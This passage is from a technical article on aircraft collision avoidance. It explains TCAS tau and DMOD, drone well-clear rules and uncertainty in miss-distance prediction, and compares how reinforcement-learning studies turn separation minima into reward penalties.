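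Planned turns can also be checked before they begin. Rahman and colleagues suggest a traffic rule that forbids an aircraft that isn't in conflict from changing its velocity in a way that would create a conflict within the look-ahead time.

Slow closure also makes the predicted miss distance unreliable, even at speeds well above the 0.1 m/s of the earlier example. If an intruder 1,000 m away is heading straight for the ownship at 5 m/s, a crosswise velocity error of 2 m/s turns the relative track by 22° and gives a predicted miss distance of 371 m instead of zero. At 102 m/s, the same error turns the track by only about 1°. Rahman and colleagues show that when only the velocity is uncertain, the possible points of closest approach lie on a circle whose diameter is the line between the two aircraft. The likely points lie on a short, nearly straight arc when closure is fast, but they can spread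 around much of the circle when it is slow, and the simple formula for σ_d then no longer works.

### Tau and the distance floor in TCAS

TCAS has to work with limited information about direction. Its estimates of bearing are generally too poor to show whether a left or a right turn would be safer, according to Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*. It therefore uses a measure of urgency, tau, that needs only the range r and the rate at which the range changes, ṙ:

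tau = −r / ṙ

The rate ṙ is negative when the aircraft are closing. In the running encounter the range is 3,162 m and the closing speed 101.2 m/s, so tau is 31.3 s, half a second more than t*. The difference comes from the miss distance:

tau = t* + d*² / (|v|²t*)

On a direct collision course, d* is zero and tau equals t*. Otherwise tau is longer than t*, and the error grows as the aircraft approach their closest point. Just before that point, the closing speed is close to zero, so tau becomes very large. In the running encounter, tau never falls below 7.7 s, and it rises again while the aircraft are still getting closer.

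A similar failure occurs much earlier when aircraft close slowly. An intruder 370 m away and closing at 2 m/s has a tau of 185 s. A program that reacts only when tau falls below 48 s, the longest warning time TCAS uses, would do nothing, even though the gentle turn described above could carry the intruder 370 m sideways in 27 s.

TCAS deals with this by adding a minimum distance called DMOD, short for "distance modification". Kuchar (2006) gives the resulting formula for modified tau:

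modified tau = −(r² − DMOD²) / (rṙ), or 0 if r < DMOD

FAA slides on TCAS list DMOD values of 0.3 to 1.3 nautical miles (556 to 2,408 m) for traffic advisories, the first level of warning. The slow intruder at 370 m is closer than the smallest of these, so its modified tau is 0 and it meets the horizontal condition for a warning however slowly it approaches.

The table compares the two measures in the running encounter, using the smallest DMOD.

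| Time to closest approach | Range | Tau | Modified tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.8 s | 3,162 m | 31.3 s | 30.3 s |
| 10 s | 1,093 m | 11.5 s | 8.5 s |
| 5 s | 643 m | 8.0 s | 2.0 s |
| 1 s | 405 m | 15.8 s | 0 s |

Modified tau differs from the time until the intruder comes within DMOD, though the two are easily confused. At the start of the encounter, modified tau is 30.3 s and that time is 26.9 s. They reach zero together because modified tau falls by more than one second per second. Kuchar uses modified tau and tau as the start and end of a "critical interval" in which a collision might occur. For straight flight, this interval contains t* whenever d* is no greater than DMOD.

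### How TCAS decides that an aircraft is a threat

TCAS interrogates nearby transponders about once a second when traffic is threatening. It estimates each intruder's range, bearing, altitude and their rates of change, then extends the motion in a straight line. Kuchar and Drumm give the timing of its two warnings:

- A traffic advisory, which alerts the pilot to nearby traffic, comes 20 to 48 s before a predicted collision, depending on altitude.
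- A resolution advisory, which tells the pilot to climb, descend or level off, comes 15 to 35 s before it, again depending on altitude.

The vertical test also combines time with distance. For a traffic advisory, the FAA slides give a time threshold of 20 to 48 s or a height difference of 850 or 1,200 ft. They describe a filter that withholds a resolution advisory if the estimated horizontal miss distance is large enough. The filter is useful because a low tau doesn't guarantee a close pass. At a relative speed of 102 m/s, tau falls to 19.6 s even for an aircraft that will pass 1,000 m away.

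To choose between climbing and descending, TCAS assumes that the intruder will keep flying straight. It also assumes that its own pilot will respond after 5 s and accelerate at a quarter of gravity to a vertical speed of 1,500 ft per minute. It predicts the vertical separation for a climb and for a descent, and picks the direction that gives more. It then looks for the gentlest instruction in that direction that achieves the required separation. Under these assumptions, an aircraft flying level climbs or descends about 460 ft by closest approach if the instruction comes 25 s beforehand, but only about 210 ft if it comes 15 s beforehand.

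The straight-line assumption is weakest when an intruder suddenly changes its vertical speed. TCAS smooths its measurements, so its estimates lag behind the real motion and may favour the wrong direction. If the track is too uncertain, TCAS holds back the resolution advisory. After issuing one, it keeps checking and can strengthen or reverse it. Waiting for a better track uses up time the pilot may need, and a late reversal can reduce separation if the pilot or the aircraft responds too slowly.

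Other software can predict these alerts. Munoz, Narkawicz and Chamberlain (2013) developed an algorithm that finds every encounter geometry that would produce a resolution advisory within a chosen look-ahead time, and proved it correct for a simplified model of aircraft motion. They intended it for drones flying among other traffic, which could use it to avoid triggering an airliner's alerts.

### The time part of well clear

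The well-clear definition for large drones uses modified tau as well. Under RTCA's DO-365 standard, a drone is no longer well clear when all of these conditions hold:

- modified tau, with a DMOD of 4,000 ft, is between 0 and 35 s
- the predicted horizontal miss distance is at most 4,000 ft
- the current height difference is at most 450 ft

The ownship in the running encounter started well clear by distance alone, but the time condition changes that result. Modified tau at the start was (3162² − 1219²) / 320,000 ≈ 26.6 s, the predicted miss distance was 392 m, and the aircraft were at the same height. The ownship had therefore already lost well clear about 7.6 s before the start, when the intruder was 3.9 km away.

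A distance-only penalty would begin when the intruder came within 4,000 ft, 19.4 s after the start. A penalty based on the full definition would begin 27 s earlier but depend more on the prediction. At 3.9 km, closest approach is about 38 s away, and a crosswise velocity error of 2 m/s moves the predicted pass by 77 m. This shift hardly matters for a pass at 392 m, but it could determine whether a pass near 4,000 ft counts as a violation.

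### Why separate bounds on time and distance go wrong

If a cautious program calculates the ranges of possible t* and d* separately and reacts to the worst combination, it may react to a pass that the sensor data rule out, because the worst t* and the worst d* can come from different situations. Suppose the data fit two possibilities: the intruder will pass 800 m away in 20 s, or it passed 50 m away 15 s ago and is now leaving. Neither case has a near mid-air collision ahead, but the separate ranges, −15 to 20 s for t* and 50 to 800 m for d*, together allow a pass at 50 m in 20 s.

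Dietrich and colleagues proved that the velocity obstacle is equivalent to a joint test on t* and d* when the data are perfect. To study imperfect data, they simulated two surface craft on crossing courses, whose relative position and individual velocities could lie anywhere within set limits. They used an optimisation program to find the bounds on t* and d* separately. They also drew 10,000 combinations of position and velocity and applied the joint test to each. By that test, 19.2% would lead to a collision.

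An ordinary velocity obstacle built from the central estimates gave a risk of zero, because all the possible ownship velocities lay outside it. To allow for uncertainty, Dietrich and colleagues enlarged the forbidden circle to cover all possible positions, then enlarged the resulting set of velocities to cover all possible velocity errors. The larger obstacle includes every velocity that would lead to a collision in at least one state within the limits, and it gave a risk of 53.1%.

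They repeated the comparison for five encounters, again with 10,000 draws each.

| Encounter | Joint test on t* and d* | Ordinary velocity obstacle | Obstacle allowing for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 69.9% | 91.7% | 100.0% |
| Head-on | 62.7% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| Overtaking | 51.9% | 55.4% | 100.0% |
| Collinear | 1.9% | 1.7% | 99.9% |
| Parallel | 21.2% | 21.6% | 100.0% |

The joint test checks each sampled state separately, so it gives the true share of samples that lead to a collision if both craft hold their velocity. The ordinary obstacle showed none of the risk in the first crossing and overstated it in the second. The larger obstacle covers every possible collision, but it barely distinguishes an encounter in which 2% of the samples collide from one in which 70% do. It may suit an alarm that must never miss a threat, but as a penalty it would teach an agent little,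 because the agent would lose points in almost every state.

These percentages depend on the limits Dietrich and colleagues chose and on treating every state within those limits as equally likely, so they are not estimates of how often real aircraft would collide.

### Choosing a manoeuvre from uncertain data

Errors in the prediction carry over into the avoidance manoeuvre. Rahman and colleagues compared two methods that would both work with perfect data:

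- The shortest-way-out method makes the smallest velocity change that leaves the velocity obstacle.
- The Modified Voltage Potential (MVP) method pushes the ownship directly away from the intruder's predicted position at closest approach.

In the running example, with a separation minimum of 4,000 ft, the shortest way out requires a velocity change of about 27 m/s, and MVP requires about 28 m/s. Either change would bring the relative velocity exactly to the edge of the cone.

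The shortest way out and MVP differ more when the aircraft converge slowly. Rahman and colleagues simulated two drones, each flying at 20 knots, whose headings differed by only 2° and which would collide if neither turned. They recalculated the predicted miss distance one second after the manoeuvre began. With position errors, it was still below the required 50 m in 99.0% of cases for the shortest way out and 48.4% for MVP. With velocity errors, the figures were 74.1% and 9.5%. When the headings differed by 30°, both methods succeeded every time.

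The geometry of the 2° case helps to explain the gap. The drones close at only 0.36 m/s. If just one of them manoeuvres, the shortest way out nearly matches their velocities, reducing the relative speed to about 0.15 m/s. MVP adds sideways motion, which raises the relative speed to about 0.83 m/s. The error in relative velocity has a standard deviation of 0.29 m/s in each direction, enough to reverse the slower relative motion but usually not the faster one.

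Problems also arise when the predicted miss distance is close to zero, because small errors make the intruder seem to pass on the left at one update and on the right at the next. The ownship may then keep reversing its turn. MVP quickly increases the predicted miss distance, so later updates are more likely to show the intruder passing on the same side.

The advantage remained when Rahman and colleagues let the aircraft correct their courses repeatedly in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator. They ran each configuration 50,000 times, with new navigation data every second and a 20% chance of losing each update. In the 2° encounter with position errors, more than 98% of MVP runs kept the drones over 50 m apart, compared with about 4% of shortest-way-out runs.

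Rahman and colleagues conjecture that maximising the miss distance is the most robust strategy under navigation errors, especially at low relative speed. They tested only two methods, in encounters between two aircraft at constant height. With perfect data, the MVP formula also aims only for the separation minimum, so the experiment is clearer evidence for pushing outwards than for maximising the distance.

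### Amazon's test of two escape directions

For a delivery drone, pushing directly away from the predicted pass can be the wrong choice. In *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (DAA means "detect and avoid"), Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of choosing an escape direction at Prime Air, Amazon's drone delivery business. Their drone detects other aircraft reliably only within about a kilometre, which leaves less than 20 s to act. It also has little room to manoeuvre, because a large detour could take it into buildings or other drones' routes.

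The first policy steers directly away from the intruder's predicted position at closest approach. The second allows for camera error. A camera shows an intruder's direction accurately but its distance poorly, so the errors in the intruder's estimated position and velocity lie mostly along the line of sight. The possible positions at closest approach are therefore close to a plane containing both aircraft's flight directions. The second policy steers at right angles to this plane, towards the side where the intruder is not expected.

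For example, suppose a drone is flying level and an aircraft crosses its path from left to right at 50 m/s. The prediction puts the aircraft 20 m to the right of the drone and 2 m above it at closest approach. The first policy moves the drone almost 30 m to the left. But if the aircraft is really 50 m further back along its path, it will be 30 m to the left of the drone's original path at that moment, only about 5 m above the drone's new position. The plane of likely positions is horizontal here, so the second policy moves the drone 30 m down, which keeps it clear in both cases.

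Callari and colleagues tested the policies on 10,000 pairs of simulated encounters. Both encounters in a pair had the same intruder path and planned drone route, but the drone carried out its avoidance manoeuvre in only one. They used an exact model of the Amazon MK30 drone's flight controller and generated most of the traffic from statistical models of real flights. The simulated detector had the same error statistics as the real one.

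Once the software raised an alert, the drone moved up to 30 m from its route in the chosen direction, kept its forward speed and began to return after 20 s. It could not revise the manoeuvre once it had begun. A collision was defined as an aircraft coming within 7 m horizontally and 3.5 m vertically of the drone, or a hot-air balloon coming within 17.5 m in any direction. An NMAC count would also include many wider passes.

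| Intruder | Encounters | Collisions without avoidance | Steering away from the point | Steering away from the plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-air balloons | 1,339 | 566 | 1 (0.2%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 2,679 | 118 | 22 (18.6%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| Helicopters | 4,585 | 234 | 38 (16.2%) | 16 (6.8%) |
| Ultralights | 1,397 | 62 | 20 (32.3%) | 5 (8.1%) |
| All | 10,000 | 980 | 81 (8.27%) | 34 (3.47%) |

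*The percentages in brackets are risk ratios.*

Most of the improvement came from causing fewer collisions. Steering away from the point caused 48 new collisions and left 33 unresolved, while steering away from the plane caused 9 and left 25 unresolved. In 56 encounters only the first policy led to a collision, and in 9 only the second did. Callari and colleagues calculate that a difference this large would arise about twice in a billion trials if the policies were equally good.

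The overall risk ratios make both policies look better than they would against other intruders, because more than half of the collisions without avoidance were with balloons, and both policies avoided all but one of those. Without the balloons, the risk ratios would be about 19% and 8%. Callari and colleagues didn't weight the intruder types by how often a drone would meet them, so the figures for each type are a better guide to the risk in a particular area.

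The ranking reversed when the drone's vertical allowance fell to 15 m and the allowance to each side stayed at 30 m. The risk ratio was 8.8% for steering away from the point and 12.7% for steering away from the plane. Steering away from the plane produced a mostly vertical escape in the large majority of encounters, so it lost about half of its displacement. Steering away from the point spread its escapes more evenly and lost much less.

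A better policy would consider how far the drone can move in each direction as well as where the intruder might be. Callari and colleagues suggest this as the next step. Both of their policies also ignore how the manoeuvre changes the time and place of closest approach.

### Penalising an uncertain prediction

A penalty based on a single predicted miss distance can reward changes that hardly affect safety. Suppose the ownship loses 100 points whenever d* is below the NMAC distance of 152 m. Closest approach is 30.8 s away, and the crosswise velocity error has a standard deviation of 5 m/s, which gives the miss distance a standard deviation of about 154 m. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chances are:

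| Predicted miss distance | Penalty from the single prediction | Chance of an NMAC | Average penalty over possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 m | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 160 m | 0 | 46% | 46 |
| 392 m | 0 | 6% | 6 |
| 500 m | 0 | 1% | 1 |

With the single prediction, moving the pass from 140 to 160 m removes the entire 100-point penalty, although the chance of an NMAC falls only from 50% to 46%. Moving it from 392 to 500 m removes most of the remaining risk but doesn't change the penalty, so even a tiny penalty for manoeuvring would teach the agent to hold course at 392 m. Averaging the penalty over the possible errors gives both manoeuvres a sensible value.

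ACAS X, the family of systems meant to succeed TCAS, does something similar when it chooses an advisory. Katz and colleagues explain that TCAS bases its decisions on a single estimate of each aircraft's state, while ACAS X uses a weighted set of possible states, which improves its performance. The samples must match the sensor's pattern of errors. For a drone with cameras, most of the error lies along the line of sight. If the samples were scattered equally in all directions, they would not reflect this, and the average penalty could favour the wrong escape.

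In training, the simulator has the true positions of both aircraft, so a designer can base the penalty on the actual miss distance and add sensor errors only to what the agent observes. A poor decision can still score well by luck, so the agent needs to train on similar encounters many times with different errors.

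## How is a threshold turned into a penalty?

A separation minimum only divides positions into acceptable and unacceptable ones, while a penalty must assign a number to every moment of a flight. The simplest penalty is one fixed number inside the minimum and zero outside it. Other penalties grow as the intruder comes closer, as a predicted loss of separation draws nearer in time, or as the predicted miss distance shrinks.

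In the formulas below, P is the penalty subtracted from the agent's reward at each time step, R is the horizontal separation minimum, and d is the current distance to the intruder.

### Penalties on the current distance

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, used a fixed penalty with two levels. Their agent flies one aircraft to a waypoint across an area of 400 by 400 km, among about 36 intruders at three flight levels. Every 30 s it picks one of 27 actions, which combine a 5° turn, a speed change of 50 knots and a change of flight level, any of which it can leave out. For each intruder at the same level:

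- P = 1 if d < 0.2 km, and the simulated flight ends
- P = 0.5 if 0.2 km ≤ d < 10 km
- P = 0 otherwise

In the densest traffic, the agent reached its waypoint in 94.1% of flights and had about 59% fewer NMACs than the next-best method. A flight could lose separation on the way and still count as a success. All the methods trained with the same reward, so the penalty doesn't explain the difference between them. If the simulator checked distances only once per 30 s step, it would have missed about 97% of head-on NMACs between aircraft each flying at 800 km/h.

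A fixed penalty doesn't affect the agent's score until the intruder comes within 10 km, even if the two aircraft are on a collision course. The agent can still learn to turn early, because training credits a penalty to earlier actions as well as to the latest one. But it has to lose separation many times first, and it needs many more flights to find out which earlier turns would have helped. Inside the threshold, the agent loses the same 0.5 points at 9.9 km as at 0.3 km, so it has little reason to widen a close pass once it can no longer stay outside 10 km.

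An early remedy was to begin the penalty outside the threshold. Brittain and Wei (2019), in *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller*, used the distance to the nearest aircraft, in nautical miles:

- P = 1 if d < 3
- P = 0.1 − 0.005d if 3 ≤ d < 10
- P = 0 otherwise

The agent loses 0.05 points at a separation of 10 nautical miles and 0.085 just outside 3, where the penalty jumps to 1. The gradual increase therefore teaches the agent that greater separation is better, but nearly all of the penalty is still added at the threshold.

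Brittain and Wei tested this on 30 airliners that entered a sector within a few minutes of each other and had to stay on their routes. Every 12 s, each aircraft chose its slowest cruising speed, its fastest or its current speed. Over 200 test runs, an average of 29.99 of the 30 aircraft crossed two intersections without losing separation, and all 30 kept their separation where two routes merged. Brittain and Wei report these results as 99.97% and 100% of conflicts resolved, but the count includes any aircraft that would have kept their separation without changing speed.

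A follow-up, *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Brittain, Yang and Wei, 2020), kept the ramp and added a penalty of 0.001 for each speed change. Every 12 s, as before, each aircraft could accelerate, decelerate or hold its speed. In three new sectors, an average of 29.99, 30 and 30 aircraft got through without losing separation, compared with 17.8, 10.4 and 17.5 when actions were random.

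A ramp can also lie inside the threshold. Aloor and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors*, trained fixed-wing aircraft to fly through narrow air corridors by choosing how fast to turn and how much to accelerate. Each aircraft loses points for the shortfall below 300 m to its neighbours in front and behind:

P = max(0, R − d), added up over the two neighbours

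The aircraft also receives a fixed conflict penalty when separation falls below 300 m. The shortfall penalty applies only below the threshold, but it is much larger for a pass at 50 m than for one at 290 m. In 100 random test runs for each traffic level and corridor layout, no aircraft collided. Separation fell below the minimum, which would have required another system to step in, less than 8% of the time in light and medium traffic and about 17% of the time in the densest traffic with a splitting corridor.

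### Formulas that slope the wrong way

A distance penalty is easy to write backwards. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) gives a collision penalty of d/R for a drone inside an obstacle's radius, where d is the distance to the obstacle's centre and R is the radius. As printed, the drone loses a full point at the edge of the circle and nothing at the centre. In the running encounter, with a radius of 1,219 m, the penalty would fall from 0.96 at 20 s to 0.33 at 30 s as the intruder came closer. Changing the penalty to 1 − d/R makes it rise as the distance shrinks.

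Two of the ramps above have similar problems in print. Aloor and Balakrishnan add the shortfall to the reward instead of subtracting it, which would reward aircraft for crowding each other. Brittain and colleagues list a slope of 0.05 instead of the 0.005 used in 2019, which would give an aircraft between 0.05 and 0.4 points per step for staying 3 to 10 nautical miles from another one. Both are probably misprints, since the accompanying text describes penalties and the trained aircraft mostly kept apart. Calculating a published formula at three or four distances before training would show whether the agent loses more points as the intruder gets closer.

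### Penalties on the predicted encounter

Air traffic controllers try to keep aircraft on paths that would stay separated even if no further instruction were given. But if a penalty applies only when separation is actually lost, two aircraft can fly straight at each other without penalty as long as one of them turns in time. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work for allowing solutions like this, which people would judge extremely unsafe in real traffic. The alternative is to penalise aircraft when their current paths would lead to a loss of separation.

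One way is to count down to the loss of separation. Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, use

P = a(L − T)/L + b(R − d)/(R − r)

Here T is the time until the soonest predicted loss of separation, L is the look-ahead time, r is the NMAC distance of 500 ft, and a and b are weights. The first part applies only if a loss of separation is predicted within the look-ahead time, and reaches its maximum when separation is lost. The second part applies only inside R, which is 5 nautical miles. An NMAC incurs a one-time penalty of 100 points, and the simulator then removes the aircraft involved. An aircraft with a predicted conflict also loses the points it would otherwise earn for flying near its desired speed.

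Aziz and Wei trained aircraft that can hover, on routes that crossed at random angles. Each second, an aircraft could speed up by 5 knots, slow down by 5 knots or hold its speed. Their preferred network, a small transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models), had 0.002 NMACs per test run, compared with 0.027 for an older design. A deeper version of the same transformer had 0.037 when trained with the same reward, so the choice of network mattered a great deal even with the penalty unchanged.

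The preferred network led to few NMACs, but aircraft still lost separation. The time that pairs of aircraft spent within 5 nautical miles of each other totaled 678 s per run on average. Aziz and Wei attribute this partly to the action set, because aircraft that can only change speed can't turn away from each other.

Another option is to penalise the predicted miss distance, which Carvell and colleagues do with

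P = (1 − d/d_max) × exp(−(d*/λ)²)

for aircraft closer than d_max, which they set to 150 nautical miles. The scaling distance λ is 5 nautical miles, the same as their separation minimum. The exponential part depends on how close the aircraft will pass, and the first factor increases the penalty as they approach each other.

The exponential penalty does not drop suddenly at the minimum separation. A predicted pass at exactly 5 nautical miles still receives 37% of the maximum penalty, and one at 10 nautical miles receives about 2%, so the agent has a reason to leave a margin. However, the curve is flat near zero, so a predicted pass at 1 nautical mile receives 96% of the maximum, almost the same as a direct hit.

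In Carvell and colleagues' task, a single program steers two airliners through an artificial sector. Every 6 s it can turn either aircraft 10° left or right or do nothing, which makes five actions. When the trained program issues several equal turns in a row, the software combines them into one instruction, such as a turn of 40°. The aircraft lost separation in one of 100 test runs. With a program trained on 37 actions, which could order large turns directly, they lost separation in nine runs. This is evidence for the smaller action set, but it doesn't show how well the penalty works compared with other forms.

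Mei and colleagues, whose drone flies among moving obstacles, combine t* and d* in one function:

P = exp(−αt*) × (1 − d*/R)² if d* < R, and 0 otherwise

The penalty keeps t* within the look-ahead time, as in the earlier conflict test. A pass must be both close and soon to receive a large penalty. The penalty uses a square so that it fades smoothly to zero at the edge of the safety distance. A second term, which decreases exponentially with the distance to the nearest obstacle, covers walls and other stationary obstacles.

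Their drone can choose any velocity in three dimensions and must cross a corridor 30 m long. With 25 fixed and 25 moving obstacles, it succeeded in 55% of flights, and in 40% without the part of the network that learns to predict these risks. With 35 moving obstacles, the figures were 50% and 30%. Each setting had only 20 flights, so the differences are three and four flights. Because the test also removed part of the network, we can't tell how much the penalty itself contributed.

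### The running encounter, scored six ways

The table applies each form to the intruder at p = (3000, 1000) m with v = (−100, −20) m/s, assuming that neither aircraft turns. The constants are illustrative. They keep the proportions of the original studies where those are known:

- The separation minimum R is 1,219 m, the well-clear distance for large drones.
- The fixed penalty is 1 inside R, and the shortfall is divided by R so that it also has a maximum of 1.
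- The outer ramp starts at 4,064 m, so that it has the same shape as the ramp from 10 to 3 nautical miles.
- The countdown has a look-ahead time of 60 s, an NMAC distance of 152 m and both weights equal to 1.
- The exponential has λ = 1,219 m and d_max = 36.6 km, which is 30 times as large, as in the original.
- The joint function has α = 0.05 per second, and the table leaves out the extra term for the nearest obstacle.

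| Penalty | 0 s | 10 s | 20 s | 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder | 3,162 m | 2,154 m | 1,166 m | 400 m |
| Fixed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shortfall inside R | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Ramp outside R, fixed inside | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1 | 1 |
| Countdown to loss of separation, then distance | 0.68 | 0.84 | 1.05 | 1.77 |
| Exponential on miss distance, scaled by distance | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
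| Joint function of t* and d* | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

The sizes in different rows aren't comparable, because a designer can multiply any of these penalties by a weight. It is more useful to compare how each penalty changes over time. The fixed penalty and the shortfall are zero for the first 19.4 s. The outer ramp gives the agent an earlier signal, but it grows by only about 0.01 in ten seconds.

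The exponential is close to its maximum from the start because 3 km is a small fraction of 36.6 km. It therefore signals a bad course, but its value is nearly the same for a conflict 30 s away as for one that is almost over. With d_max = 5 km, the four values would be 0.33, 0.51, 0.69 and 0.83.

The last three forms penalize a bad course at every step, so they also penalize waiting to turn. With one-second steps, an agent that holds course for the first 10 s loses about 8 points under the exponential penalty, but none under the fixed penalty if it can still turn away before the intruder reaches the circle.

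A penalty based on predicted distance can change suddenly when either aircraft turns. In the next table, the aircraft stay at their starting positions and only the relative velocity changes.

| Relative velocity | Predicted miss distance | Countdown | Exponential | Joint function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−100, −33.3) m/s | 0 m | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| (−100, −20) m/s | 392 m | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
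| (−100, 7) m/s | 1,207 m | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| (−100, 8) m/s | 1,236 m | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

The distance is 3,162 m in every row, so the penalties on current distance don't change. The countdown penalty is nearly the same for a direct collision and a pass at 392 m, then drops from 0.54 to 0 when a 1 m/s change in velocity moves the predicted pass just outside the circle. The exponential and the joint function have no such sudden drop.

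A sudden change in the penalty is useful if the ownship made the turn, because the agent learns within one step that the turn helped. The distance between the aircraft would take many seconds to show this. If the intruder turned, the agent gains or loses points for something it didn't do. Training can average this out, but it takes more flights.

All of these forms can also account for height. Replacing d/R with the cylindrical norm from the closest-approach calculation makes the shortfall 1 − max(h/D, |z|/H), or 0 if that is negative. For the intruder that climbs through the well-clear cylinder, this shortfall peaks at 0.16 because the intruder cuts through only the cylinder's upper corner. A shortfall based on horizontal distance alone would peak at 0.68 for the same flight.

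### Once per event or every second

The intruder in the running encounter spends about 22.6 s inside the 1,219 m circle. A charge of 1 point per second therefore costs 22.6 points, while a charge per event costs the same however long the event lasts. The time inside the circle is

2√(R² − d*²) / |v|

so a per-second charge depends on speed as well as distance. If the relative speed were half as high, the same pass at 392 m would last 45.3 s and cost twice as much. A pass at 200 m at twice the original speed would last only 11.8 s and cost about half as much as the original, although it is nearly twice as close.

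Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the penalty. A per-second penalty makes sense for the risk that one aircraft turns unexpectedly, because two aircraft that stay close together for a long time have more opportunity to collide. It also gives an agent already inside the circle a reason to leave. But if the penalty is meant to reflect the distance at closest approach, it penalizes fast passes too little.

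With a per-event penalty, an agent that has entered the circle can stay there without further penalty. If it flies along the edge, small movements in and out may count as many events. Designers can avoid these repeated penalties by ending an event only when the separation exceeds R by some margin, such as 10%.

The penalty can also be based on the closest distance so far. At each step the program calculates the shortfall 1 − d/R and penalizes only the amount by which it exceeds the previous maximum. In the running example these penalties add up to 1 − 392/1219 = 0.68 at any speed, and the agent still gets feedback as the intruder approaches. The agent's input must include the closest distance so far, since the next penalty depends on it.

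Descriptions of a reward sometimes leave unclear whether a penalty applies once per event or at every time step. In the text, Li and colleagues give a penalty of 0.5 for each loss of separation event, but their formula applies 0.5 at every 30 s step. The difference is small for two aircraft meeting head-on, because they are within 10 km of each other for only about 45 s. An aircraft passing another 1 km to the side and 50 knots faster would stay within 10 km of it for almost 13 minutes. Under the formula, the total penalty would be about 13, compared with 1 for an NMAC that ends the flight.

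The length of a time step also matters because many programs apply the penalty per step, so the same penalty adds up to different totals in different simulators. The table shows how many times an agent would receive a per-step penalty in the running encounter if its first step were at 0 s. The last column is calculated from the discount factor of 0.99 per step that all five of these studies use. With this factor, a penalty 69 steps ahead has half the weight of an immediate one. Depending on the step length, 69 steps may last about a minute or more than half an hour.

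| Time step | Study | Charges in the running encounter | Delay that halves a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | Aziz and Wei | 23 | 1.1 min |
| 6 s | Carvell and colleagues | 4 | 6.9 min |
| 12 s | Brittain and Wei; Brittain and colleagues | 2 | 14 min |
| 30 s | Li and colleagues | 1 | 34 min |

Shortening the step from 12 s to 1 s without changing anything else makes the separation penalty about twelve times as heavy relative to any one-off reward, such as a bonus for reaching the destination. Multiplying each step's penalty by the length of the step prevents this. To keep the discount per second the same, the discount factor must also change from 0.99 to 0.99^(1/12), or about 0.9992.

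### Several intruders

With more than one intruder, the program has to combine several penalties into one number. Brittain and Wei count only the nearest aircraft. This keeps the penalty from growing with traffic, but the nearest aircraft isn't always the most dangerous. Suppose a second aircraft flies alongside the ownship, 1,300 m away and at the same velocity. It would be the nearest aircraft for the first 18.6 s of the running encounter, so the approaching intruder would not affect the ramp until less than a second before it entered the circle.

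Aziz and Wei avoid this by using the intruder with the shortest time to loss of separation. They use the nearest intruder only for the distance part of their formula, so the two parts may refer to different aircraft.

Li and colleagues add up the penalties for all intruders, so the agent gets credit for each conflict it resolves, even if others remain. But the total grows with traffic. Their training starts with 3 intruders and ends with 36, so separation counts for more and more relative to the fixed reward for reaching the waypoint. Aloor and Balakrishnan limit this growth by adding up the penalties for only two neighbours, one in front and one behind, however many aircraft are in the corridor.

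A third option, used by Mei and colleagues, is to calculate the risk in each horizontal direction and penalize only the highest. An agent facing two equal threats then gains nothing until it resolves both. They soften the maximum slightly when combining obstacles at different heights, so several threats in the same direction count for a little more than one.

The way a penalty combines several intruders can change the best manoeuvre. For example, suppose the ownship is on a line between two intruders, 1,000 m from one and 1,100 m from the other. The shortfalls below 1,219 m, as fractions of that distance, are 0.18 and 0.10. Moving 50 m towards the more distant intruder makes both shortfalls 0.14. The nearest-aircraft and worst-case penalties fall from 0.18 to 0.14, so the agent learns to fly in the middle. The sum stays at 0.28, so it gives the agent no incentive to move. Squaring each shortfall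 before adding them would make the middle preferable again, because squaring penalises larger shortfalls disproportionately.

### One aircraft or both

If only one aircraft is learning and the others follow fixed paths, as in the study by Li and colleagues, only that aircraft can be penalized. When every aircraft learns, the designer has to decide which ones are responsible for a loss of separation. Brittain and Wei penalize only the two aircraft that come too close to each other. All of their aircraft share one neural network, which learns from the experience of every aircraft, and Brittain and Wei expect this to encourage cooperation.

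Penalizing each aircraft separately can still leave a conflict unresolved. In the running example, each would lose 22.6 points at 1 point per second. Suppose either aircraft could prevent this by taking a detour that loses it 30 points. Neither would gain by taking the detour, because it would lose more points than the penalty takes. If they shared a single score, the detour would be worthwhile, because it would avoid a combined penalty of 45.2 points. If the detour lost only 10 points, each aircraft would gain by turning, but it would gain even more if the other turned instead.

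A single score for the pair removes this disagreement. Carvell and colleagues effectively use one, because one program steers both aircraft and receives one penalty for the distance between them. A shared score works less well for larger groups. If 30 aircraft share a score, each one's turn has only a small effect on the total, so the agent needs more training to learn which turns helped.

Designers can also use right-of-way rules to divide the penalty between aircraft. If a drone must yield to a crewed aircraft, the drone can receive the full penalty. When two drones must avoid each other, penalizing both is more natural. The aircraft with priority should probably still receive some penalty in simulations where it also learns, because otherwise it could turn towards the other aircraft without being penalized.

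## How heavy should the penalty be against the cost of manoeuvring?

The ratio between the penalty for a collision and the cost of a manoeuvre determines how much collision risk an agent will accept to avoid one manoeuvre. The size of a separation penalty means little by itself, because doubling every number in a reward would leave the best policy unchanged.

### The one-step rule

Suppose the agent has only one chance to act. A collision costs C points and a manoeuvre costs m points. The chance of a collision is p₀ on the present course and p₁ after the manoeuvre, so the expected costs are

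hold course: p₀C

manoeuvre: m + p₁C

The manoeuvre has the lower cost only if

p₀ − p₁ > m/C

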